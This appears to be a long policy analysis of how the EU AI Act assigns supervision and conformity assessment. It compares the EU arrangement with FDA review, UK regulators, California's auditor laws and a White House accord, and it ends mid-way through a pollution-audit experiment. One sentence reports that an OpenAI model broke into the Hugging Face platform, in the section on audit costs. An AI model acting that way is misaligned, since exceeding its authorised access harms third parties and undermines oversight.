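The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. This changes little for ChatGPT, because its developer also makes the underlying model. It matters more for platforms whose AI systems run on another company's model, since the AI Office now supervises those systems too. The four exceptions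 do not apply to AI in platforms.

In both cases, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If a school buys an AI system from a large developer, a national authority therefore supervises the school, and the AI Office supervises the developer.

A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the law must send a request to the AI Office through its country's contact point, because it cannot open its own case. The request must name the company and describe the facts, the provisions at issue and the authority's reasons for suspicion. The AI Office has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it will not. The investigation has no deadline, and the amendment does not let the national authority take over a case that the AI Office declines.

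During an investigation, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. A company can end the case by offering commitments, which the AI Office makes binding and can enforce. Otherwise, the AI Office can order changes, impose fines and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. It must warn the national authority before taking a system off that country's market and must publish its decisions.

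A company under investigation may also see the AI Office's file, apart from confidential and internal documents. The Commission has drafted more detailed rules on this, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports them but recommends stronger protection for third parties who supply information. Employees and customers are the most likely to know about a fault, and they have the most to lose if the company finds out who reported it.

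The AI Office is responsible for outside assessments before sale, but notified bodies carry them out, so the Office does not need to build a testing laboratory. It still needs some ability to judge those bodies, because the Commission can withdraw the task from one that does it badly.

### Who supervises the four example systems

The CV-screening tool has no default supervisor, so who supervises it depends on the country. It would be the new AI agency under the Spanish draft, most probably the Federal Network Agency in Germany, and in Ireland whichever of the 15 bodies is responsible for employment. If a very large job-networking platform built the tool into its service, the AI Office would take over supervision of the provider in every country.

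When one developer makes both an exam-marking tool and its underlying model, the AI Office supervises that developer, while national authorities supervise the schools that use the tool. If a small company had built the same tool on that developer's model, the national authority would supervise the company and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

The chest X-ray software goes to the authority for medical devices, even if its manufacturer built it on its own general-purpose model.

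The data protection authority or another equally independent body normally supervises a system that searches footage for a suspect's face. But if the seller built the system on its own general-purpose model, on a literal reading the AI Office would supervise the seller, and the data protection authority would supervise only the police force. This is because the exception for policing covers only systems that the police provide themselves. The legislators had insisted on specially independent supervisors for police AI, and it is doubtful that they meant to replace them with a part of the Commission whenever the seller is a large AI developer.

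### Sector knowledge and scarce skills

CMS argues for sector regulators because AI will soon be present in every activity, so nobody can regulate banking without also regulating the AI that banks use. A central bank knows which lending decisions are normal, and a medical regulator knows what happens to a patient when software misses a tumour. An AI specialist could measure the software's error rate without knowing whether it was acceptable. The legislators accepted this argument when they excluded product and financial AI from the AI Office's supervision, citing the "specific sectoral supervision" that already exists.

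The argument for sector regulators is weaker in employment and education, where there may be no regulator with the relevant knowledge. An authority that checks working hours and workplace safety has no obvious advantage in detecting bias in a ranking of applicants. A central authority displaces little expertise in these areas, so Spain's plan to give them to one agency is easier to defend than a central authority for medical devices would be.

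The main argument for central supervision is that few people can examine an AI model. Article 70 requires authorities to have permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights and safety. Fifteen bodies would each have to compete for such people. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports that Germany's TÜV association welcomed the decision to centralize supervision in the Federal Network Agency and called for the agency to build capacity quickly. The association's members need a working approval process before they can sell assessments.

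Centralising supervision does not create experts either. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Uuk. The Act allows authorities to share expertise. The AI Office may appoint experts from national authorities with their agreement, ask those authorities to investigate on its behalf and support joint investigations across countries.

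A country could apply the same idea nationally, with a central team testing models and a sector regulator deciding what the results mean for patients or borrowers. This would use the knowledge of both, and it fits the German and Irish designs better than having each regulator work alone. Nobody can yet show that it works in practice, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

### Consistency and independence

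Several hundred authorities apply the Act, so two of them may well reach different conclusions about the same product. CMS expects some contradictory interpretations, at least in the first years. The Act's process for resolving these disagreements begins when a national authority restricts a system and tells the others. If another country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. In the meantime, the European AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, is supposed to keep practice similar.

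This procedure is better at correcting an authority that is too strict than one that is too lenient. If one country bans a CV-screening tool, the others will hear of it and can object, but if a country never examines the tool, there is no measure to challenge. Supervision at EU level avoids this problem for the systems it covers, but a single mistaken or missing decision then affects the whole EU. The legislators gave coherence as a reason for expanding the AI Office's role.

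The EU's data protection authorities, which meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), asked for a large role before any country had settled its supervisory design. The board recommended that states appoint data protection authorities to supervise AI systems used in policing, migration and justice. It also asked states to consider them for the rest of Annex III, especially where the use of personal data could affect people's rights, but not for areas such as finance where the Act prescribes another supervisor. gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) reproduces the recommendation.

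The EDPB (2024) described the AI Act and data protection law as complementary, and both would apply to most hiring or credit systems. The board was also asking for more power for its own members, the data protection authorities. Its proposal still has an advantage, because communications regulators and ministries cannot always match the independence from government that EU law already requires of these authorities.

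A supervisor's independence matters most when the state deploys the AI system. Governments use AI to decide who receives benefits, and Annex III lists these systems under essential services, where the strict independence rule for police AI does not apply. Hungary has made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. Article 70 requires the minister to act impartially, but a minister who finds a fault in another department's benefits system has to embarrass a colleague. Spain's agency is autonomous but belongs to a government department, so its independence will depend partly on who can appoint and dismiss its leaders.

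The AI Office is not independent of politics either, since it is part of the Commission. According to the same *New York Times* reporting, the Commission's president and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs. A government can legitimately weigh those costs, but doing so could make the Commission reluctant to fine a large foreign developer. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the president's party, has said that enforcement of the Act is not at the level he would like.

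### Cases that fall between authorities

Dividing supervision also creates cases that each authority can reasonably consider another's responsibility. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in March that member states were struggling to arrange cooperation across sectors and borders, with no easy solution. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a company that built it on its own general-purpose model. The financial supervisor oversees the bank's use of the system. The AI Office oversees the company, because the exception for finance covers only systems that financial institutions provide themselves. If women start receiving worse scores, the cause could be the bank's settings or the company's model, and neither authority can investigate both.

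The financial supervisor and the AI Office could still help each other. The supervisor can examine the bank and send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Act obliges national authorities to assist the AI Office. But the request needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting the company, and the evidence may be inside a model that the supervisor has no power to examine. Meanwhile, the bank can keep using the system unless the supervisor finds grounds in the bank's own conduct to intervene.

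Supervision can also have gaps inside the Commission. Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, examined how the Digital Services Act and the AI Act both apply to ChatGPT. According to Uuk's summary of her analysis, the Digital Services Act is the main law for risks from the service's design and use, such as those to elections and minors, but it does not regulate model training. Böswald sees the largest remaining gap between the Commission's two enforcement teams and recommends that they connect their risk assessments.

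The preamble to the July amendment tells the teams to coordinate and to start any examination of the platform's AI from its risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. But it also states that information obtained under one law may be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from being penalised under one law because of documents they handed over under the other. It also means that a Commission official who finds evidence of a faulty AI system may need the company's permission before a colleague at the AI Office can use it.

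## How other countries assign the audit task

The EU relies on private assessors for most outside checks before sale and on several hundred public authorities afterwards. In the United States, a federal agency reviews medical AI itself, while some states are starting to regulate private auditors of AI more generally. The United Kingdom leaves AI to its existing regulators.

### A public agency reviews the product

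The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. If the company with the chest X-ray software wanted to sell it there, it would apply to the FDA, whose own engineers, statisticians and doctors would read the application and decide. For some low- and moderate-risk devices, a company may pay an accredited private firm to do the first review, but the FDA still decides.

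The X-ray company would most likely use 510(k) clearance, which requires it to show that its software is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the US market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The company describes the software and submits test results, typically from X-rays that radiologists have already labelled. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's public list, or 96%, had taken this route. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo procedure, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

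The FDA says its review covers a device's overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were diverse enough for the device's intended use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that companies explain where their training and test data came from, keep the two separate, and report results for different groups of patients.

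An EU notified body must sometimes do its own tests, but FDA reviewers normally judge the company's results, and any further data they request, without running the software themselves. Assigning audits to public staff therefore does not guarantee that anyone outside the company tests the model.

The FDA has far more experience of this work than any EU body has of assessing systems under the AI Act. Its list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the total a year earlier as 1,451. Both totals are approximate counts of products. The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* lists devices by submission, so two versions of the same product can appear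 separately. It also holds devices whose summaries appear too late for one update until a later one.

Nearly all this experience is with narrow tools, many of which read medical images. The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. The FDA's record is therefore weak evidence of how well the same kind of review would work for a system built on a general-purpose model.

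### Approving updates before they exist

AI companies often want to retrain their models after sale. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Suppose the X-ray company expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain its software on their images. Its plan would have three parts:

- a description of the changes it intends to make;
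- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including the results the new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will control those risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The company can then release updates that follow the plan without another application. It normally has to apply again for an update that goes beyond the plan, such as one that lets the device detect a new disease.

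This spares both sides a review for every update, and it makes the company commit to a pass mark before it sees the results. But the company runs the later tests and decides whether the update has passed, so for those updates the arrangement comes close to internal control under rules that a public agency has approved. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that keep learning after sale. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the documentation for the first assessment.

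### Gaps in the evidence for medical AI

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the companies reported only retrospective studies, which test a device on data that hospitals have already collected. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site. When the researchers trained models to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from one hospital system, the models performed substantially worse on X-rays from others.

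Lin and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) found similar gaps in a larger sample. Of the summaries for 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, about 95% gave no demographic information about the patients studied, and almost half did not state the study design. Only six devices had reported results from randomised trials.

Both studies relied on public summaries, so they cannot show what the FDA's reviewers saw. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the agency released summaries in a July 2025 update of 211 devices but omitted most of the information in the applications. Some of the missing details may be in the confidential files, but a hospital still cannot learn from the summary whether the X-ray software works on its own patients.

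The FDA model has two clear advantages over private assessors. A company cannot look for a more lenient assessor, and the reviewers see every competing product, so they can recognise an unusually weak study. Its drawbacks include dependence on one agency's budget and judgement. Also, under the 510(k) procedure, a company must show that its device is as safe and effective as an older one, so a low standard of evidence for the older device can carry over to its successors.

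The model is also hard to copy for hiring or education. The FDA could add AI to an approval system that already existed for medical devices, but no comparable agency approves recruitment software. A government that wanted one would have to create the agency and a requirement to get its approval.

### Existing regulators with light central support

The UK has no general law that requires outside assessment of high-risk AI. In its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. The principles are not law, so regulators can enforce them only through powers they already have. Medical AI still falls under medical device law, which relies on private assessors much as EU law does.

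A CV-screening tool can go on sale in the UK without an outside check. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, can examine how the tool uses personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. In *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the ICO reported on its voluntary audits of companies that develop or provide such tools.

Some of the hiring tools the ICO audited let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name, and some collected far more personal data than they needed. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. Data protection inspectors can evidently find serious faults in hiring tools without a new AI law. But the tools were already in use, and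 the audits were voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined. The ICO can also compel an audit, but only to check compliance with data protection law.

The centre supplies advice, coordination and some technical expertise. Four regulators, including the ICO and the financial regulator, work together on digital issues through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The government also runs the AI Security Institute, which has a large technical staff and tests the most advanced models by agreement with their developers. The institute is not a regulator and cannot block a release. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and directed it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime. Bias in hiring tools is therefore not the main concern of the country's strongest public team for testing models.

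Later in 2025 the government turned to private auditors. In September it published a roadmap for a market in AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems, and promised an £11 million innovation fund. It also planned to bring organisations together to define the profession's skills and ethical standards. In October it proposed an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could try out AI under supervision while regulators relaxed some rules.

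A change in data protection law made inspections after sale more important. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in early 2026, gives companies more freedom to fully automate significant decisions about people. Companies must tell people about these decisions and allow them to contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

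The UK approach is cheap and quick to start because it needs no new agency, no one has to wait for a certificate, and each regulator already knows its field. But someone harmed by a hiring tool may have to work out which regulator covers the problem, and each regulator sees only the part covered by the law it enforces. Central support would help more if a regulator such as the ICO could call on specialists to test a hiring model.

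### States that approve the auditors

Some US states are regulating the auditors themselves. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that create a framework for verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, can assess the risks of AI systems and can manage conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending organisations for reasons such as misrepresenting their findings.

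The second law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could satisfy that definition by examining a company's procedures without testing its model.

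If the company behind the CV-screening tool sells it in California in 2029, the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require it to hire an auditor, whereas New York City already requires bias audits of hiring tools. If the company commissions a covered audit anyway, it chooses and pays a registered auditor. A designated verification organisation may charge market rates, but its payment may not depend on the result.

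If the auditor finds that the tool disadvantages women, SB 813 does not give the auditor or the state power to stop the sale, and it does not require the auditor to report the finding to the state. Verification organisations must submit an annual report, which covers their methods, funding and governance. The company's main legal benefit comes if a rejected applicant sues, because an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in court.

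An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law replaced the commission with an existing agency and working groups. The working groups will help identify standards and must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

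Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that separate California rules could fragment regulation. The concern is reasonable, since other states are also acting. SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for similar requirements elsewhere.

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to undergo an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors. EY reported in 2026 that a draft federal bill from two members of the House of Representatives would require audits of frontier developers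 nationwide.

Approving auditors helps prepare for any law that later requires audits, and it can cover sectors that have no regulator. But it does not give auditors a reliable way to test AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to design evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

The cost can be high too. METR, an outside evaluation organisation, used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Tokens are the units in which companies sell the use of their models, and OpenAI paid for the ones METR used. Few auditors of hiring tools would need to spend so much, but a small auditor could not have taken on that investigation without OpenAI's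 help.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed an agreement with President Trump that includes outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

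The accord is voluntary and covers developers of frontier models, not high-risk uses such as hiring or medical diagnosis. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on one of these models has no duties under the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

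In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has adopted standards for the controls under review. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

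The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". An auditor could do the first job largely by reviewing procedures and records, but the second would require regular access to the models.

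Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified, what counts as independent or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow assignment and still keep its promise. Desai's criticism is sound, although she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors because she runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits.

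The accord can at least start quickly. The companies will have auditors about a year before the EU's Annex III rules apply, and the auditors may develop methods that regulators can later use. For now, each company chooses its auditor, defines the work and decides what to do about the findings.

### Who pays, chooses and decides

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who can stop a sale | Who holds the technical staff |
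|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of medical AI | Manufacturers, through fees, and taxpayers | The FDA assigns its own reviewers, except where a company may use an accredited firm for the first review | The FDA | The FDA |
| UK regulators | Taxpayers and regulated organisations, through fees | Each regulator decides whom to inspect | Depends on the sector; the ICO can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully | Each regulator, and the AI Security Institute for advanced models |
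| California's approved auditors | The audited company | The audited company, from the state register after 2029 begins | Nobody under SB 813 | Private auditors |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Only the developer itself | The developer and its auditor |

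## Approving private assessors and keeping them independent

California has until 2028 to publish its criteria for AI auditors. The EU already has a procedure for approving assessors. Its member states have approved private product assessors for decades, and Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act extend that system to AI. An approved assessor becomes a notified body, and its certificates are valid in every member state.

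### From application to approval

A testing company in Munich that wants to assess the AI in chest X-ray software first applies to its country's notifying authority. The application describes the assessments the company wants to carry out and the types of AI system they would cover, and includes an accreditation certificate if the company has one. Without a certificate, the company must, under the Act as adopted by the European Union (2024), supply all the documents the authority needs to verify and regularly monitor its compliance with Article 31.

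To pass the competence check in Article 31, the company needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant kinds of AI and data, and enough expertise of its own to judge the work of any outside specialist it hires. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. The company, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using the systems they assess, and they may not sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The European Union's *Recital 126* (2024) adds suitable cybersecurity to these requirements, since an assessor will hold other companies' secrets.

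The notifying authority can make this check itself. As Zenner notes, a state may instead leave the check and later monitoring to its national accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority. Each country has only one such body, so an assessor cannot look for a more lenient accreditor at home. Accreditors typically read the applicant's procedures, visit its offices and watch its staff carry out an assessment. They return periodically to check whether the work is still good enough.

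Accreditors judge applicants against international standards, which differ by type of work. ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for auditors of management systems, and EN ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products. EN ISO/IEC 17065 is the preferred standard for work under Annex VII. The Annex VII procedure covers both the quality management system and the AI system, and EN ISO/IEC 17065 suits it because it draws on the other two standards for audits and tests. It also requires someone who did not take part in the evaluation to make the final decision on the certificate.

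These standards set general rules for assessors in any field, so a company can satisfy all of them and know nothing about neural networks. Accreditors therefore have to add their own criteria for AI. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers AI, but it is for auditors who certify a company's AI management system under the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001. That certificate does not replace an assessment under Annex VII.

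The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the July 2026 amendment, promised guidelines on the competence of AI assessors and on how to approve them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, offers a model in *Technical Competence Requirements for CRA Notified Bodies* (2026), which sets out the experience and training that assessors need under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. ENISA warns that these assessors will also need skills specific to harmonised standards that are still in development. AI assessors will likewise need skills specific to standards that are unfinished.

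Once the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool. The European Union's *Article 30 Notification procedure* (2024) requires the notification to include full details of the assessment activities, the types of AI system and the evidence of competence. The recipients then have two weeks to object if the company holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not. If nobody objects, the company can start work; otherwise, the Commission decides whether it can.

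Two weeks is very little time for a ministry in Lisbon to examine a testing company in Munich. In practice, other countries have to trust the first authority and its accreditation body, even though a careless approval in one country lets weak certificates into all of them. To limit this risk, the Act bars notifying authorities from selling assessments or consultancy, and the officials who examine an applicant may not also decide whether to approve it. The Commission can investigate a notified body that it doubts. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the approval.

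### What the codes say about competence

A notified body may assess only the types of AI system named in its approval. The July 2026 amendment added Annex XIV, a list of codes that applicants and authorities must use to describe those types. Codes starting with AIP or AIB show where the AI is used, and codes starting with AIH show how it works.

| Codes | What they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI under each of the eleven product laws in Section A of Annex I |
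| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
| AIH 0101 | Rule-based and expert systems, search and optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0204 | Machine learning on structured data, on signals and audio, on text, and on images and video |
| AIH 0205 | Systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose AI models |
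| AIH 0401 | Emerging technologies that no other code covers, including agentic AI |

The Munich company would apply for AIP 0111, because the medical devices law is the eleventh in Section A, and for AIH 0204, because X-rays are images. If a client later added a language model that drafts the radiologist's report, the company would also need AIH 0301, because the codes for ordinary machine learning exclude generative AI. To certify another client's face recognition system, the company would still need AIB 0201, although its experience with images would help.

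The 14 codes for uses and eight for technologies make 112 possible pairs. The European Union says in the amendment's preamble that combining the codes should ensure that notified bodies are "fully competent" for the systems they assess. This is plausible for X-ray software, where the two codes describe a fairly uniform kind of product. It is less plausible for AIH 0301, a single code that covers a program drafting medical reports, a toy that talks to children and an emotion-recognition tool built on a language model. An assessor has to check the report-drafting program for invented findings and the toy for what it might tell a frightened young child.

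The single code can reasonably be defended. Generative systems share many weaknesses. For example, their answers can change when a prompt is reworded slightly, or overnight when a supplier updates the system. An assessor who understands these weaknesses in one product is better prepared to assess the next, and the AIP or AIB code is supposed to cover knowledge of the use. A much more detailed list of codes would also go out of date quickly.

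AI agents plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that most agents have the same basic design, a language model that can call on outside tools, whether they process refunds or screen job applicants. An agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A technology code covers none of these, so AIH 0301 can at most show that an assessor understands how generative AI works and fails.

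The code for the use fills this gap only if the assessor has shown that it can assess the use and the technology together, and Annex XIV does not specify whether it must. A company approved for toys, medical devices and generative AI might have shown its knowledge of generative AI only on talking toys. A notifying authority could prevent this by asking for a complete trial assessment for each pair of codes. It would also have to decide which code covers agents, because Annex XIV lists agentic AI under AIH 0401, which is for technologies that no other code covers, but most agents run on a general-purpose model and so also fit AIH 0301. The Commission can split or move codes without a new law.

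### A single application and a temporary power

Most of the likely applicants already assess products under another EU law. The amendment lets them submit a single application for both laws, undergo a joint examination, and reuse documents from their existing approval. A body approved under several Section A laws has to apply only once for the AI Act.

The authority that approved a body for its sector also handles the single application, unless the member state chooses another. This helps countries that are late in appointing a notifying authority under the AI Act, because they may already have one that approves lift inspectors, for example. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur already approves assessors of radio equipment and takes on the corresponding work under the AI Act. However, the single application exists only where the sector's own law provides for it.

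The amendment also lets existing product assessors assess AI systems against the AI Act's requirements before they are approved under the Act. The authority must have checked, as part of their existing approval, that they meet four of Article 31's conditions: they are independent of the provider, they do not design AI systems or sell advice that would compromise their independence, they work with integrity and competence, and they have enough in-house expertise, including staff who know the relevant types of AI. Few sector authorities are likely to have checked for this AI expertise when they approved a lift or toy assessor, so the fourth condition, read strictly, could exclude many of the bodies the amendment is meant to help.

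Assessors that use this power must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028, but what happens to them after that date is less clear. The preamble describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the AI rules for products apply on 2 August 2028. The article sets only a deadline for applying, which suggests that an assessor could continue while its application is pending. The article carries more legal weight than the preamble, but a manufacturer would be taking a risk if its certificate depended on this reading.

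The temporary power does not cover biometric systems outside the product laws, although the rules for those systems apply earlier, on 2 December 2027. A company selling face recognition to shopping centres may then need a notified body with one of the new AIB codes, and no existing product assessor can do the assessment instead.

### How many bodies have approval

*Article 35* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the bodies notified under the Act and what each may assess. The list is a starting point for anyone who needs an assessor, but it probably contains few or no bodies. This estimate is inferred from the timetable, not taken from an official count.

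Assessors have legally been able to apply for approval since August 2025, but the codes they must use in their applications have existed only since July 2026. In a comment on the political agreement behind the July amendment, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, said that authorities could not start approving AI assessors until the EU and the member states had adopted further rules. It thought this might happen in early 2027. If Team-NB is right, the first biometric assessors will have less than a year between applying and their clients' deadline for certificates.

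Team-NB predicted bottlenecks, differences between countries and a "failed implementation" for medical devices. It represents companies that want quick and simple approval, so it has reason to sound alarmed, but its members have been through a very similar process.

### What happened with medical devices

In 2017 the EU replaced its laws on medical devices with two stricter regulations, one for devices in general and one for laboratory tests. Every assessor needed a new approval, however long it had been in business. In 2020 only 18 bodies had one for devices in general, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The number grew to 36 in 2022 and 52 in 2025. Legislators had to postpone the start of the general regulation by a year, to May 2021, and later gave manufacturers with old certificates several more years to switch.

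The Commission has funded regular surveys of the assessors, and all the assessors answered the latest one. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers had filed 31,902 applications under the general regulation and received about 18,000 certificates by the end of February 2026. The difference is not a direct measure of the backlog, because some applications failed or only concerned changes to existing certificates, and a single application can lead to several certificates.

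Waiting times are a better guide. In 48% of answers to Team-NB's survey, a new certificate took 13 to 18 months on average, and in 22% it took longer. In an earlier Commission survey, summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of notified bodies needed 13 to 18 months when they assessed both the quality management system and the product, and 29% needed 19 to 24 months. These figures are partly estimates, since only 17 of the 53 bodies have a system that can report how long certification takes, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's previous survey.

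Assessors cause less than half of the delay. IPN reports that an application spends 58% of the time with the manufacturer, and that incomplete files are the most common reason for refusing one. In the institute's survey, 48 of 52 bodies said that manufacturers ask to postpone submitting their technical documentation. The problem is likely to be worse for AI, because manufacturers have never written these files before and have no finished standards to follow. The EU has since adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/977, which is meant to make certification times more predictable, according to *EU MDR & IVDR Update* by the consultancy I3CGlobal.

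If the same waiting times apply to AI, a company that wants to launch new X-ray software on 2 August 2028 should apply between February and July 2027. Team-NB estimates that authorities may have only just begun approving AI assessors by then, so the company would depend on the temporary power.

The medical assessors will also be busy certifying older devices under the new regulation. Manufacturers that still hold old certificates have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to make the move, depending on the device. At the end of 2025, 42% of notified bodies reported that fewer than a quarter of these clients had moved all their devices. The assessors could therefore face a final rush of medical applications just as the first rush of AI applications arrives.

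Staff numbers are not growing fast enough to absorb both. Team-NB reported the first fall in more than ten years, with 8% fewer employees and 21% fewer contractors working on assessments. The institute's survey, which covers more bodies and a shorter period, found the total almost unchanged at 4,897 full-time posts. Contractors fill nearly a quarter of these posts and must be as independent of the manufacturer as the notified body itself. Still, 48 of the 52 bodies were accepting new clients.

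None of these surveys measured how many assessors understand AI. The institute counted 854 posts with clinical expertise but did not count AI specialists. Team-NB's members have some experience because they already assess medical devices that contain AI, and in 2024 the association published a questionnaire to help them. The questionnaire is evidence that they know what to ask, but it doesn't establish whether they would recognise a wrong answer.

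In public, Team-NB talks mostly about procedure and capacity. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it welcomed plans for member states to coordinate their approvals because time was short. Later that year, it warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI, Taylor reported in *Euro Roundup* (2025). It would be easier to believe that the shortage is only one of numbers, not skill, if Team-NB published how many AI staff its members have and what those staff can do.

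### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

More assessors would shorten the queue, but they would also compete harder for clients. The provider chooses and pays its notified body, so an assessor with a reputation for strictness may lose business to a more accommodating one. Article 31 forbids many other conflicts of interest but not this one.

The best evidence of how such an arrangement affects auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors needed official approval, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

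The researchers randomly left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under a new one. The new system differed in four ways:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

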